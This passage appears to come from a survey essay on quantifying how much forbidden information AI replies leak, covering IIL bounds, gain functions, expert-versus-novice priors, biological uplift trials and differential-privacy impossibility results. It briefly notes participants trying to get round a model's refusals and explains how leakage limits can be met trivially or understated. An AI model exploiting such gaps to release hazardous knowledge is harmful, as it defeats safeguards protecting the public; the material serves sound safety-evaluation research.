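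The operators think that is too revealing and add a second step, which passes on every "no" and turns a "yes" into a "no" half the time. This time it turns the "yes" into a "no". Dan, who knows how both steps work but sees only the final output, gives "no" a probability of 5/9. The true answer is "no", so Dan guesses right and Carol guesses wrong, even though Dan's best guess looks less reliable than Carol's and the second step therefore seems to have made the answer safer.

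The extra noise helps on average. Over all possible runs, someone in Carol's position guesses correctly 67 per cent of the time and someone in Dan's position 58 per cent. It didn't help in this run, but only the operators can tell, because they know the true answer. Similarly, a provider that makes its assistant vaguer about a sensitive subject may reduce the average leak while replacing a particular misleading reply with an accurate one.

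The traditional measure can also make a safe step look harmful. Soares and colleagues describe a table of places that two people visited, which the publisher scrambles before release. An adversary who sees the scrambled table becomes 6/7 sure of one reconstruction of the visits, while one who sees the unscrambled table is only 2/3 sure of another. By the traditional measure, the scrambled release therefore looks more dangerous. But the unscrambled table rules out the first reconstruction, so judged against that better knowledge, the adversary who is 6/7 sure has no chance of being right.

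An evaluator with an answer key is in the same position as the database operators. Suppose again that the adversary trusts an assistant about coins 80 per cent of the time, but this time the coin has landed tails and the assistant says "heads". The adversary's belief in heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With the adversary's own posterior as the baseline, 0.28 bits have leaked. The evaluator, who knows the coin landed tails, uses the log ratio for tails, which is −1.32 bits. The adversary has good reason to act on the reply, but it has made them less likely to guess correctly. Soares and colleagues argue that, for someone protecting the answer, a negative figure like this is an improvement in privacy.

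### What the proofs about expected IIL assume

The choice of baseline also affects how to read the theorems about expected IIL. Glukhov and colleagues use a single joint distribution in their proofs, so the adversary's posteriors, weighted by the probability of the replies that produce them, must average to the prior. This is called coherent updating. In the coin example, the adversary expects to reach 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, which average to the 0.5 they started with. If they expected to become more confident in heads on average, they should already have been more confident.

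This condition puts a low upper bound on expected IIL. The bound can be calculated from an identity in the appendix, which states that expected IIL equals the entropy of the forbidden answers before the replies minus their average entropy after them. Let p be the prior for a single forbidden answer and q the posterior, which varies with the replies.

Expected IIL = average of [q log (q ÷ p)]

= average of [q log q] + (average of q) × log (1 ÷ p)

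= average of [q log q] + p log (1 ÷ p)

The last line replaces the average of q with p, which is valid only if the adversary updates coherently. Because q is never more than 1, q log q is never positive. Expected IIL is therefore at most p log (1 ÷ p), and it reaches that value only if every possible conversation leaves the adversary certain that the forbidden answer is right or certain that it is wrong. This bound is largest when p is 1/e, or about 0.37, where it equals 0.53 bits.

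The table compares this ceiling with the highest score when the forbidden answer is the true one and the system always reveals it. Both are in bits.

| Prior for the forbidden answer | Highest score, truth fixed | Highest expected IIL, coherent updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.37 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

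In the planet quiz, full disclosure to a reader who has no idea of the answer scores 2 bits if the truth is fixed and half a bit under coherent updating. The half bit is an average over the four worlds the reader thinks possible. In three of them, which the evaluator knows aren't real, the system names another planet and the score is zero.

The gap is widest for an adversary who is confidently wrong. One who gives the truth a probability of 0.01 can score 6.64 bits when the truth is fixed. Under coherent updating they contribute at most 0.07 bits, because by their own estimate they have only a 1 per cent chance of learning that the forbidden answer is right.

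In the same paper's experiments, Glukhov and colleagues treat one answer as true and score the adversary's belief in the option that an answer key marks correct. They report average IIL of 0.95 and 0.59 on biology questions for two language models acting as the adversary. Both averages are above the 0.53 ceiling, but the second exceeds it by less than its standard error of 0.09, so on its own it would be weak evidence. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. With natural logarithms, the ceiling would be 0.37, and both averages would exceed it by more than two standard errors.

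None of this contradicts the theorem, because the experiment and the theorem measure different things. A system that knows the answers will push the adversary towards the right option far more often than towards a wrong one, so the posterior for the right option averages well above the prior. This would happen even if the adversary updated perfectly, so the averages are not evidence that the models reason badly. Whether language models update coherently has to be judged from other evidence.

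How expected IIL is calculated matters to anyone who wants to turn the theorems into a safety limit. Glukhov and colleagues propose that a provider guarantee that expected IIL stays below a chosen limit whatever the adversary asks. Suppose a provider sets the limit at 0.6 bits for a question with one forbidden answer. If the provider calculates expected IIL as the proofs do, every possible system meets the limit, including one that tells everyone the answer. If it calculates the average with the truth fixed, that same system has an expected IIL of 2 bits against an adversary who starts with no idea of the answer, which exceeds the limit.

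## Leakage as a better chance of success

A provider who caps leakage in bits presumably wants to limit what an adversary can do. Smith argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that a cap on the drop in entropy doesn't achieve this, and gave two small programs to show why. Each takes a secret number of 64 binary digits, with every value equally likely. The all-or-nothing program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints "1". The last-digits program always prints the last nine binary digits.

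An adversary who gets one guess is far more likely to learn the secret from the all-or-nothing program than from the last-digits program. The all-or-nothing program reveals the secret whenever it is divisible by 8, which happens one time in eight. The last-digits program leaves 55 binary digits unknown, so a guess succeeds about once in 36 quadrillion attempts. Measured by entropy, however, the last-digits program leaks more, at 9 bits against about 8.2. Entropy ranks the programs wrongly for this adversary because it averages over all the outputs, and the all-or-nothing program reveals almost nothing in seven runs out of eight.

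### One guess

Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. An adversary with one guess should name the most probable option, so their chance of success before any reply is

V before = the largest p(x)

Smith calls this the vulnerability of the secret, and later authors call it Bayes vulnerability. After a reply y, the adversary names whichever option is now most probable. Averaging over the possible replies gives

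V after = Σ P(y) × the largest p(x | y)

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio:

log₂ (V after ÷ V before)

The name comes from min-entropy, which is the logarithm of 1 ÷ V. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits and the last-digits program leaks 9.

If all the options are equally likely at first and each option determines the reply, V after is simply the number of different replies divided by the number of options. In the planet quiz, any yes-or-no question that could get either reply raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 2/4. "Is it a rocky planet?" and "Is it Jupiter?" therefore both leak 1 bit, although mutual information is higher for the question about rocky planets and expected IIL is higher for the one about Jupiter.

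Smith noticed that two questions with equal leakage can lead to very different results when a caller keeps asking questions of the same kind. For the safe with a million equally likely combinations, asking whether one particular combination is correct doubles the caller's chance of opening it, from one in a million to two in a million, which is 1 bit of leakage. Asking whether the combination is in the upper half of the range also doubles it. But after 20 questions, a caller who tests one combination at a time has a chance of 21 in a million, while a caller who halves the range each time has found the combination.

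Smith defended the restriction to one guess by pointing out that an adversary with *m* guesses succeeds with at most *m* times the one-guess probability, so if one guess is very unlikely to succeed, a few won't help much. He also conceded that one number can't cover every threat. He gave the example of a program that prints all of the secret except its last three binary digits. It always leaves eight candidates, so a single guess succeeds one time in eight, the same as for the all-or-nothing program. An adversary with eight guesses would much prefer the program that hides three digits. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program might be more useful, because the adversary would know when they had the answer and could avoid guessing the rest of the time.

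### Several kinds of adversary

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, a paper that Smith co-wrote, made the adversary's situation part of the calculation. They describe it with a gain function g(w, x), a table that lists how much each action w is worth to the adversary if the truth is x. The adversary picks the action with the highest expected gain, before and after the reply:

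V_g before = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

V_g after = Σ P(y) × [max over w of Σ p(x | y) g(w, x)]

Additive leakage = V_g after − V_g before

Multiplicative leakage = V_g after ÷ V_g before, usually given as a logarithm

If each action is a single guess, worth 1 when right and 0 when wrong, V_g is Bayes vulnerability and the logarithm of the ratio is min-entropy leakage.

Suppose a truthful hint cuts four equally likely options to two. The entropy falls by 1 bit whichever adversary receives the hint, but the benefit differs. The chance of success rises from 0.25 to 0.5 for an adversary with one guess, and from 0.5 to 1 for an adversary with two. A cautious adversary scores +1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Giving an answer that has probability p has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9, so this adversary should answer only if it is at least 90 per cent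 sure. The expected score of a guess is −6.5 before the hint and −4 after it, so the cautious adversary abstains both times and gains nothing.

The table adds a second hint, which settles the question.

| Value of the best action | Four options | Two options | One option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two guesses | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy in bits | 2 | 1 | 0 |

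The second hint adds nothing for the adversary with two guesses, but it accounts for the cautious adversary's entire gain. The first hint can still help the cautious adversary. In the planet quiz, the hints could be "it's a giant planet" and "it isn't Neptune". Either one alone leaves the cautious adversary abstaining and so scores zero, but together they score 1.

The three adversaries would also ask different questions. Someone with two guesses is certain to succeed after asking "Is it a rocky planet?" but has only a 75 per cent chance after asking "Is it Jupiter?" The cautious adversary gains nothing from the first question but an average of 0.25 from the second, because a "yes" would make them certain. For someone with one guess, the two questions are equally good.

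This framework can easily express limits on attempts. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) includes a "k-tries" gain function, in which an action is a set of k guesses and the gain is 1 if the set contains the truth. For example, a caller who has heard the shop's rule and the delivery date has eight combinations left, so with three tries before the alarm goes off, their chance of success is 3/8. If the adversary can keep trying but each attempt counts against them, the gain can be minus the number of attempts used. Trying four equally likely options in turn takes 2.5 attempts on average and trying two takes 1.5, so the first hint saves one attempt on average.

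Gain functions can also give credit for partial answers. In the rye loaf recipe with ten steps and four options for each, IIL gave almost no weight to learning five of the steps. If the gain is instead the share of steps the adversary gets right, the expected gain is 0.25 for blind guessing, 0.625 for knowing five steps and 0.925 for knowing nine. An evaluator who thinks that only a complete recipe is useful can set the gain to 1 for all ten steps and 0 for anything less. Either choice makes the evaluator's assumption explicit, so others can inspect it.

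The actions don't have to be guesses. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) allows almost any set of actions but excludes gain functions that make a secret infinitely valuable. Suppose a gambler can bet any whole number of euros on a coin at even odds. If the chance of winning is exactly 50 per cent, the expected winnings are zero for any bet, but at 50.1 per cent they grow without limit as the bet increases, so the smallest hint would count as an infinite leak.

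### Differences and ratios

The same reply can have high multiplicative leakage but almost no additive leakage. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis et al., 2014) describes a list of 1,000 users' passwords, each with 1,024 equally likely values, and a program that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. For an adversary who wants any one user's password, the chance of success rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. For an adversary who wants the whole list, it rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰. Both chances grow 1,024-fold, so the multiplicative leakage is 10 bits in each case. The additive leakage is 0.999 for the first adversary and practically zero for the second.

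The difference can also mislead. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems far more serious than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, but the additive leakage is 0.3 for both. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only if both measures are large. The weight in IIL has a similar effect.

An evaluator comparing two systems against the same adversary can use either the difference or the ratio. Both systems start from the same V_g, so the two measures rank them in the same order, though the ratio requires that starting value to be above zero. The choice does matter for an absolute figure. Multiplying every gain by ten leaves the ratio unchanged but makes the difference ten times as large, so the difference needs a unit. Penalties can also make the ratio undefined, as they do for the cautious adversary, whose ratio is 0 ÷ 0 after the first hint and 1 ÷ 0 after the second. Evaluators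 who want to penalize failure will usually need the difference.

### The value of a reply

Decision theorists called additive leakage the value of information long before anyone applied the idea to secrets. It is the expected payoff of the best decision made with the information, minus the expected payoff of the best decision made without it. Alvim and colleagues point out that if the gains are in money, additive leakage is the adversary's expected monetary gain from an attack, which the adversary can weigh against the attack's cost.

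Suppose one of four boxes contains €100 and a clue narrows the four to two. The clue is worth €25 to someone who may open one box and €50 to someone who may open two. If it costs €30, only the person who may open two boxes should buy it.

Information that can't change a person's decision is worth nothing, however much it changes their beliefs. Alvim and colleagues use a cancer test as an example. One person in 125 has the disease, and the test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 7 per cent of those who don't. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8 per cent to about 9 per cent. But the best guess is still "no cancer", so for an adversary who only wants to guess right, the test leaks nothing. If correctly naming a cancer is worth 124 times as much as correctly ruling one out, the same test leaks about 0.87 bits. This weighting is closer to how a doctor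 would judge the test, since a missed cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm.

### Choosing the gain function

However, someone has to fill in the table, and the provider rarely knows what the adversary wants. The value of information can also change. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a person's favourite dish, which may be harmless to reveal today but sensitive once researchers link diet to a particular disease. An evaluator could also abuse the choice of values by assuming a cautious adversary in order to report zero leakage for the first hint.

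Any single number for leakage already depends on a choice of gain function. Alvim and colleagues (2019) admit that the many available measures look like "a bit of a zoo", but they prove that for any measure of a secret's exposure that meets two conditions, some gain function produces exactly that measure. The measure must change without jumps as the adversary's beliefs change, and information must never lower it on average.

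Entropy corresponds to the gain function from Soares and colleagues' game, in which Bob and Alice each announced probabilities and received a penalty of log(1/p). A provider who reports the average drop in entropy therefore assumes, intentionally or not, that the adversary has that payoff.

The same is true of expected IIL, if the adversary updates coherently. Let q be the adversary's probability for the forbidden answer. Expected IIL is then the average of q log q after the replies minus its value before them, and q log q meets the conditions of the theorem once a constant is added to keep it above zero. A matching gain function is easy to find. The adversary announces a number r between 0 and 1 and receives

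ln r + 1 − r if the forbidden answer is right

−r if it is wrong

The expected payoff, q ln r + q − r, is highest when r equals q, where it equals q ln q. Expected IIL in natural units is therefore the additive leakage for this adversary. Few real adversaries are likely to face such a payoff. The equivalence doesn't hold for averages taken with the truth fixed, such as those in Glukhov and colleagues' experiments.

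This reply shows that an evaluator can't avoid choosing a gain function, but it gives no reason to trust any particular choice. Reporting the leakage for a few plausible adversaries is a sensible precaution, because readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on which adversary is assumed. A provider that doesn't know the adversary's aims can instead use limits on leakage that hold for every prior and every gain function.

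## Novices, experts and people one fact short of the answer

An assistant's reply can help a well-informed adversary more than a beginner, and not help an expert at all. Suppose a bicycle lock has three dials with four positions each, which makes 64 combinations, and the assistant reveals the position of one dial. For a stranger who knows nothing about the combination, the chance of guessing it rises from 1/64 to 1/16. The owner's sister remembers the other two dials, so her chance rises from 1/4 to 1. The owner already knows the combination and gains nothing.

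The chance of success quadruples for both the stranger and the sister, so the log ratio is 2 bits for each. IIL multiplies the log ratio by the posterior, which gives 0.125 bits for the stranger and 2 bits for the sister. The table shows the IIL in bits for people initially missing different numbers of dials, when the replies reveal one, two or all three dials.

| Dials missing at the start | One revealed | Two revealed | Three revealed |
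|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.125 | 1 | 6 |
| Two | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| One | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant reveals one of the three dials, leakage rises with the person's knowledge and drops to zero only when they know everything. If it reveals all three, leakage falls steadily as knowledge grows. So an evaluator who finds that today's system mostly helps near-experts can't assume that a more capable one will too.

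In the table, the assistant reveals dials the person was missing. If it instead names one of the three at random, the sister already knows it two times out of three, and her average IIL falls to 0.67 bits, still well above the stranger's 0.125. But the average log ratio is now 2 bits for the stranger and 0.67 for the sister, so an evaluator using the plain log ratio would conclude that the stranger gains more.

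### A fact that is worthless alone

For some questions, a reply that gives one person the answer tells a beginner nothing. Suppose two people flip coins in separate rooms and the forbidden answer is whether the coins match. (If each coin is a random bit, 0 or 1, the answer is the sum of the two, with 2 counted as 0.) A reply reveals that the first coin landed heads. Someone who has seen neither coin thought a match was 50 per cent likely and still does, so the leakage is zero by every measure described so far. Someone who has seen the second coin goes from 50 per cent to certainty, a leakage of 1 bit.

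The jump is just as sudden with ten coins if the question is whether the number of heads is even. A person who has seen eight coins learns nothing about the answer from a ninth, but a person who has seen nine gains the full bit from the tenth. Shannon's cipher for "yes" and "no" works the same way, since the intercepted digit reveals the message only to someone who has the key.

In the two-coin case, both people began with the same prior for the answer, so a preliminary test consisting only of the question "Do the coins match?" would put them in the same group. To predict how much a reply will leak, an evaluator has to know what related facts each person holds as well as their prior for the answer.

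### Deciding who counts as a novice

Most evaluators use training as a stand-in for what people know. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a trial of an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers set a maximum level of training for each subject, and a minimum for every subject except nuclear. In biology, participants had to have completed at least one college-level course but not a major or minor in the field. The researchers thought people below the minimum could not act on a system's guidance and people above the maximum could manage without it.

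Excluding everyone above the maximum assumes they are all like the owner of the lock, but some will be more like the sister. Gupta and colleagues also argue that including trained people would inflate the measured effect by mixing their existing ability with the system's contribution. This seems wrong for a trial with a control group, because comparing trained participants with equally trained controls cancels out existing ability, and any participants who already know everything lower the average gain. Their better reason is that developers' safety policies mostly concern whether a system newly enables people who posed no threat before, and experts are not in that group. But that is a decision about whom to worry about, and the largest leakage may still be to people above the maximum.

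"Novice" also means different things in different trials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, looked for people who reported little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done biology lab work. Someone who had never taken a biology course could have joined the Los Alamos trial but would have been too unskilled for the biology part of Gupta and colleagues' trial.

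A record of similar tasks a person has completed without help would be better evidence than a list of courses, and a test before the trial would be better still. For the lock, the evaluator could ask for the probability of each position on each dial separately, which would distinguish the sister from the stranger. Gupta and colleagues did something similar with about a third of their participants, who wrote a plan without the model on the first day, as a baseline, and revised it with the model on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the measured gain includes whatever people achieve by looking at their work again. At Los Alamos, one more person in each group finished the task on a second attempt, after brief advice from a specialist.

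### What happens if the prior is wrong

An evaluator who mistakes the sister for a stranger can understate or overstate the leakage. If they calculate both the prior and the posterior for a stranger, they report 0.125 bits when the true figure is 2. If they compare her actual posterior of 1 with a stranger's prior of 1/64, they report 6 bits and credit the assistant with two dials that she remembered herself. An evaluator who mistakes her for an expert like the owner reports no leakage.

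Averaging probabilities across a mixed group causes a further error. Suppose 100 people read the reply that reveals one dial. Eighty are strangers, ten are missing only that dial and ten know the whole combination. The average probability they assign to the right combination rises from 0.1375 to 0.25, and applying the IIL formula to those two averages gives 0.22 bits. Scoring each person first and then averaging the scores gives 0.30 bits. By the log-sum inequality, averaging the probabilities first can never give the higher figure, so it tends to hide leakage.

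The 0.30 figure is also misleading on its own, because nobody in the group gained 0.30 bits. Two thirds of the total comes from the ten people who were missing one dial, and a provider that read the figure as a small leak to everyone would miss this.

### OpenAI's trial with students and experts

In trials with people, evaluators usually report uplift, the difference in performance between participants with the AI and a comparison group without it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial that separated participants by expertise. The trial used GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

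OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet and what they already knew. The other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone completed five research tasks about biological threats. Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4.

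Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts with the internet alone. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no improvement in the originality of the answers or the time they took. Each of the four conditions had only 25 people, so the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

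These figures are weak evidence that experts gain more than students, because the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The student group was also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

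The marking may have favoured experts too. A participant who missed an early step in a task got no credit for later steps in the same part of the answer, so good advice about a late step couldn't raise the score of someone who had failed an early one. This doesn't make the marking unfair, since a plan that fails at the start does fail, but some of the difference between the groups could come from how the scores reward partial knowledge.

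### The dispute over significance

OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant. It ran a separate test for each measure, task and group. Running more tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent cut-off by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, a gain would count as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than once in 200 trials. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

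Critics objected to that footnote, as Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction suits a search through many unrelated results, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that five coins will all land heads only once in 32 attempts on average.

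Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural thing to test, but the coin comparison overstates the evidence because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the 25 with GPT-4 were slightly more skilled by chance, they would tend to do better on every task, so the five results are not independent like five coin flips.

The trial's results for high scores are also weaker than they look. OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 on each task. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 did so, against 1 of the 25 without it, which Marcus described as a fourfold increase. But if five of the 50 experts would have reached that score whatever tools they had, a random split would put at least four of those five in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time.

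The trial was small, so its failure to reach statistical significance doesn't show that there was no gain. OpenAI wrote that missing a real risk may be far worse than raising a false alarm. The trial is modest evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts somewhat, but it is unknown whether experts gained more or less than students did.

### What later trials found

Later researchers have mostly studied novices. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants and show only OpenAI's as having a sample split between experts and students. The list includes a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift.

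Zhang and colleagues come closest to a comparison by expertise. They compared novices who were given several 2025 models with novices who had only the internet. Average accuracy was about 5 per cent without the models and over 17 per cent with them. The paper's main figure, a 4.16-fold improvement, is a ratio of odds, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On a virology test, novices scored 0.051 without the models and 0.277 with them, while experts using only the internet scored 0.222. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 without the models and 0.413 with them, and experts scored 0.310. Experts scored higher than the assisted novices on a molecular biology test, by 0.325 to 0.253.

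These results show that a 2025 model could help a beginner outscore an unaided expert on some written tests. They don't show that beginners gain more than experts would, because Zhang and colleagues report no scores for experts using the models. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

Another task from Zhang and colleagues suggests that how much a model helps depends on what people already have. In this long design exercise, every participant received the published paper that the task was based on, and the models made no clear difference. Novices scored 0.58 without them and 0.53 with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the part of the job where the models would have helped most. That fits the lock example, where a reply adds nothing if everybody already knows the dial setting it reveals. But the evidence is weak, because some participants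 received incomplete instructions and some models refused to answer.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of harmless security work, suggests that less experienced people gain more from working with a language model. Of the several detection tasks it covers, the benefit was clearest in spotting network intrusions, where participants had less direct experience. Gupta and colleagues' results varied by subject instead. They found material uplift, by their own criteria, only in the radiological part of the trial. In at least one subject, help with writing a plan from scratch and help with revising an existing one had significant effects in opposite directions.

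The size of these trials limits which gains they can detect. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that uplift can't show up if most of the control group succeeds anyway, and they recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without the AI. But if a task is very hard, too few people may succeed even with help for the trial to detect a difference. If 25 strangers tried the bicycle lock without help and 25 tried it after learning one dial, the expected number of successes would be 0.4 in the first group and 1.6 in the second, and a trial of this size would usually miss that difference. If everyone had started out missing only that dial, the expected numbers would be about 6 and 25. Hard tasks can also turn out harder than planned. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with novices, found completion rates well below what forecasters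 had predicted.

None of these trials gave the same unrestricted system to beginners, near-experts and experts, so the pattern in the lock table remains untested on people.

### Large gains for a few, small gains for many

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word doesn't specify which quantity a study estimates. One study might report how much the average participant gains, and another might report how many participants become able to do something they couldn't do before. These two measures can support opposite conclusions.

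Suppose 1,000 beginners and 1,000 near-experts each use an assistant to answer a quiz question. The beginners' chance of being right rises from 1/64 to 1/4, and the near-experts' from 85 to 92 per cent. Suppose also that some people, like the cautious adversary who loses heavily by being wrong, will act only if they are at least 90 per cent sure.

| | Beginners | Near-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average IIL in bits | 1 | 0.11 |
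| Additional correct answers, if everyone guesses once | 234 | 70 |
| People newly at least 90 per cent sure | 0 | 1,000 |

The beginners are the greater concern if we measure risk by average leakage, or if a wrong guess has no penalty. But if people act only when they are confident, the assistant has made all 1,000 near-experts willing to act and has not affected whether the beginners act.

A rule based on average gains can miss the near-experts. Gupta and colleagues count an improvement as material only if it is statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the scale. The beginners' gain of 23 percentage points would meet the size condition, but the near-experts' gain of 7 points would not. The 0.88-point gain that OpenAI reported for experts would also have just missed it, since a scale from 1 to 10 spans 9 points, and 10 per cent of that is 0.9.

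Counting how many people succeed requires a threshold, and nobody knows where the real one is. OpenAI chose a score of 8 out of 10 and also tried other cut-offs. Marcus objected that any cut-off throws information away, and also argued that a single malicious expert who got "over the hump" would matter more than the average. These points are compatible, because a score of 8 in a five-hour exercise may be far from the level that matters in the real world. Evaluators can rely less on one cut-off by reporting how many people pass each of several.

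Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people could now obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. Their results make this plausible, but an average score doesn't show how many people scored above the expert average. A score of 0.277 could come from a whole group just above the expert average or from a few very high scorers. Only ten people without a science background took the multiple-choice tests, so even a count of those who scored above the expert average would be a poor estimate of how common such people are.

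The number of people in each group also matters, and a trial's sample doesn't provide it. OpenAI recruited equal numbers of students and experts, although far more people have taken a biology course than have a doctorate in it. If there were 100 beginners for every near-expert in the quiz example, the beginners' additional correct answers would rise from 234 to more than 23,000, but the number of beginners at least 90 per cent sure would still be zero.

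## Planning for the worst-case adversary

The provider of a public AI system doesn't know who its users are or what they already know, so it can't average leakage over them with any confidence. It can instead work out the leakage for every kind of adversary it wants to guard against and plan for the highest figure. Glukhov and colleagues define their safety limit this way. They write Φ for a collection of priors and require that

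largest expected IIL, over every prior in Φ and every choice of k questions ≤ ε

where the provider chooses the limit ε. A limit that holds for the worst member of the collection holds for all the others, so the provider needn't know how common each kind of person is.

The result depends on who is in Φ. For example, a caller who has never heard of the shop's rule learns nothing from the reply that gives the delivery date of the bakery's safe, while a caller who knows the rule gains 1.06 bits. If Φ contains only these two, the largest leakage is 1.06 bits. Adding someone who knows both the rule and the number of bolts raises the largest leakage to 8.5 bits for the same reply.

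A larger collection also means that honest users get fewer answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that passes on a reply with a probability equal to the limit divided by the largest leakage, and otherwise returns a blank. If the limit is 0.5 bits and the delivery date is the most revealing thing the assistant can say, the baker waiting for a van would get an answer 47 per cent of the time with the smaller collection and 6 per cent with the larger one.

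The definition also takes the worst case over the adversary's questions. Alvim and colleagues treat that part as a game between a defender and an attacker, with the prior held fixed. In one of their examples, Don has a secret number, 0 or 1, and Alice names 0 or 1. Don picks one of two programs for a server to run. One announces whether his number is at most Alice's, and the other announces whether it is at least Alice's. If Alice knows which program is running, she can name a number that makes the announcement reveal Don's. If Don picks the program by a secret coin flip and Alice initially thinks 0 and 1 equally likely, she guesses right 75 per cent of the time whichever number she names, and Don can't do better than that against her best choice. But this result depends on Alice's prior, so Don would have to redo the calculation if she had heard rumours about his number.

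### Dalenius's goal and the argument against it

Decades ago, statisticians who publish data about people faced the question of whom to guard against. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that a published statistic discloses something about a person if it lets anyone determine a fact about them more accurately than they could without it. The corresponding goal is that people should learn nothing about an individual from a release that nobody could learn without it. According to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), Dalenius wrote that eliminating disclosure was "not operationally feasible" and would unreasonably restrict what statisticians could publish.

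Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, confirmed that concession by proving that no useful release can meet the goal against an adversary with arbitrary background knowledge. In her example, exact heights are sensitive and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little, but combined with the published average it reveals Gross's exact height. The adversary learns her height even if she isn't in the database.

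In an example from the blog post *cynthia dwork and a brilliant idea* (2015), an official accidentally reveals that someone gave a charity twice as much as the average donor. If the charity later reports that its 200 donors gave €10,000 in total, anyone who heard the official can work out that the average gift was €50 and that the person gave €100.

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives the general argument in full, from four premises.

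1. The release is useful, which means that it answers questions whose answers its readers couldn't predict. (A blank page protects everyone.) These answers must also be harder to guess than the secret.
2. The data almost always contain some secret that a person who knows only general facts about the data is very unlikely to guess.
3. The release doesn't give the secret away by itself, so a reader with no background information remains very unlikely to name it.
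4. The adversary may hold any background information at all, including a note from somebody who has seen the data.

Some note exists that reveals the secret when combined with the release but is useless without it. Suppose a library publishes the number of books it lent last month, 12,847, and nobody outside could have predicted the last digit. The secret is the last digit of a locker code, 4. Someone who knows both digits adds 7 and 4 and passes on the last digit of the total, 1. To a person who has only this note, all ten digits are equally likely to be the secret. A person who also has the library's figure can add 10 to the 1, subtract 7, and get 4. The note works like the coded message in Shannon's cipher, and the library's published figure contains the key.

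Unlike a random digit, real answers are partly predictable, so the proof uses a randomness extractor, which turns long answers into a short string that is almost uniformly random. The argument still holds if noise is added to the release, as long as the release stays close to the truth, because another kind of extractor tolerates small errors. The argument relies on the fact that someone who knows the data can predict most of what a useful release will contain. It doesn't apply to encryption, because someone who knows the message still can't predict the ciphertext an eavesdropper will see.

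The fourth premise is the most questionable. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived", and a helper who knows the locker code could just hand it over. But people do make remarks like the ones about Terry Gross and the donor. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers everyone, but it doesn't show how many people a particular release would help. Dwork proposed differential privacy in response to this result.

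All four premises can hold for an AI system. If a friend has told a caller that "the combination is the delivery date and then 04", the caller can work out the whole combination from the delivery date. The friend could have tied the hint to any other fact the caller didn't know, even one unrelated to safes. If Φ includes every possible piece of background knowledge, every useful answer leaks something to somebody.

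### Assumptions about how the data arose

Dwork and Naor's result holds even if everybody agrees on how likely each possible database is. Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) considered the case where people disagree, and proved that guaranteeing privacy under every possible distribution of the data severely restricts how useful a release can be. Their example is a medical database in which Bob's record matches those of many other patients.

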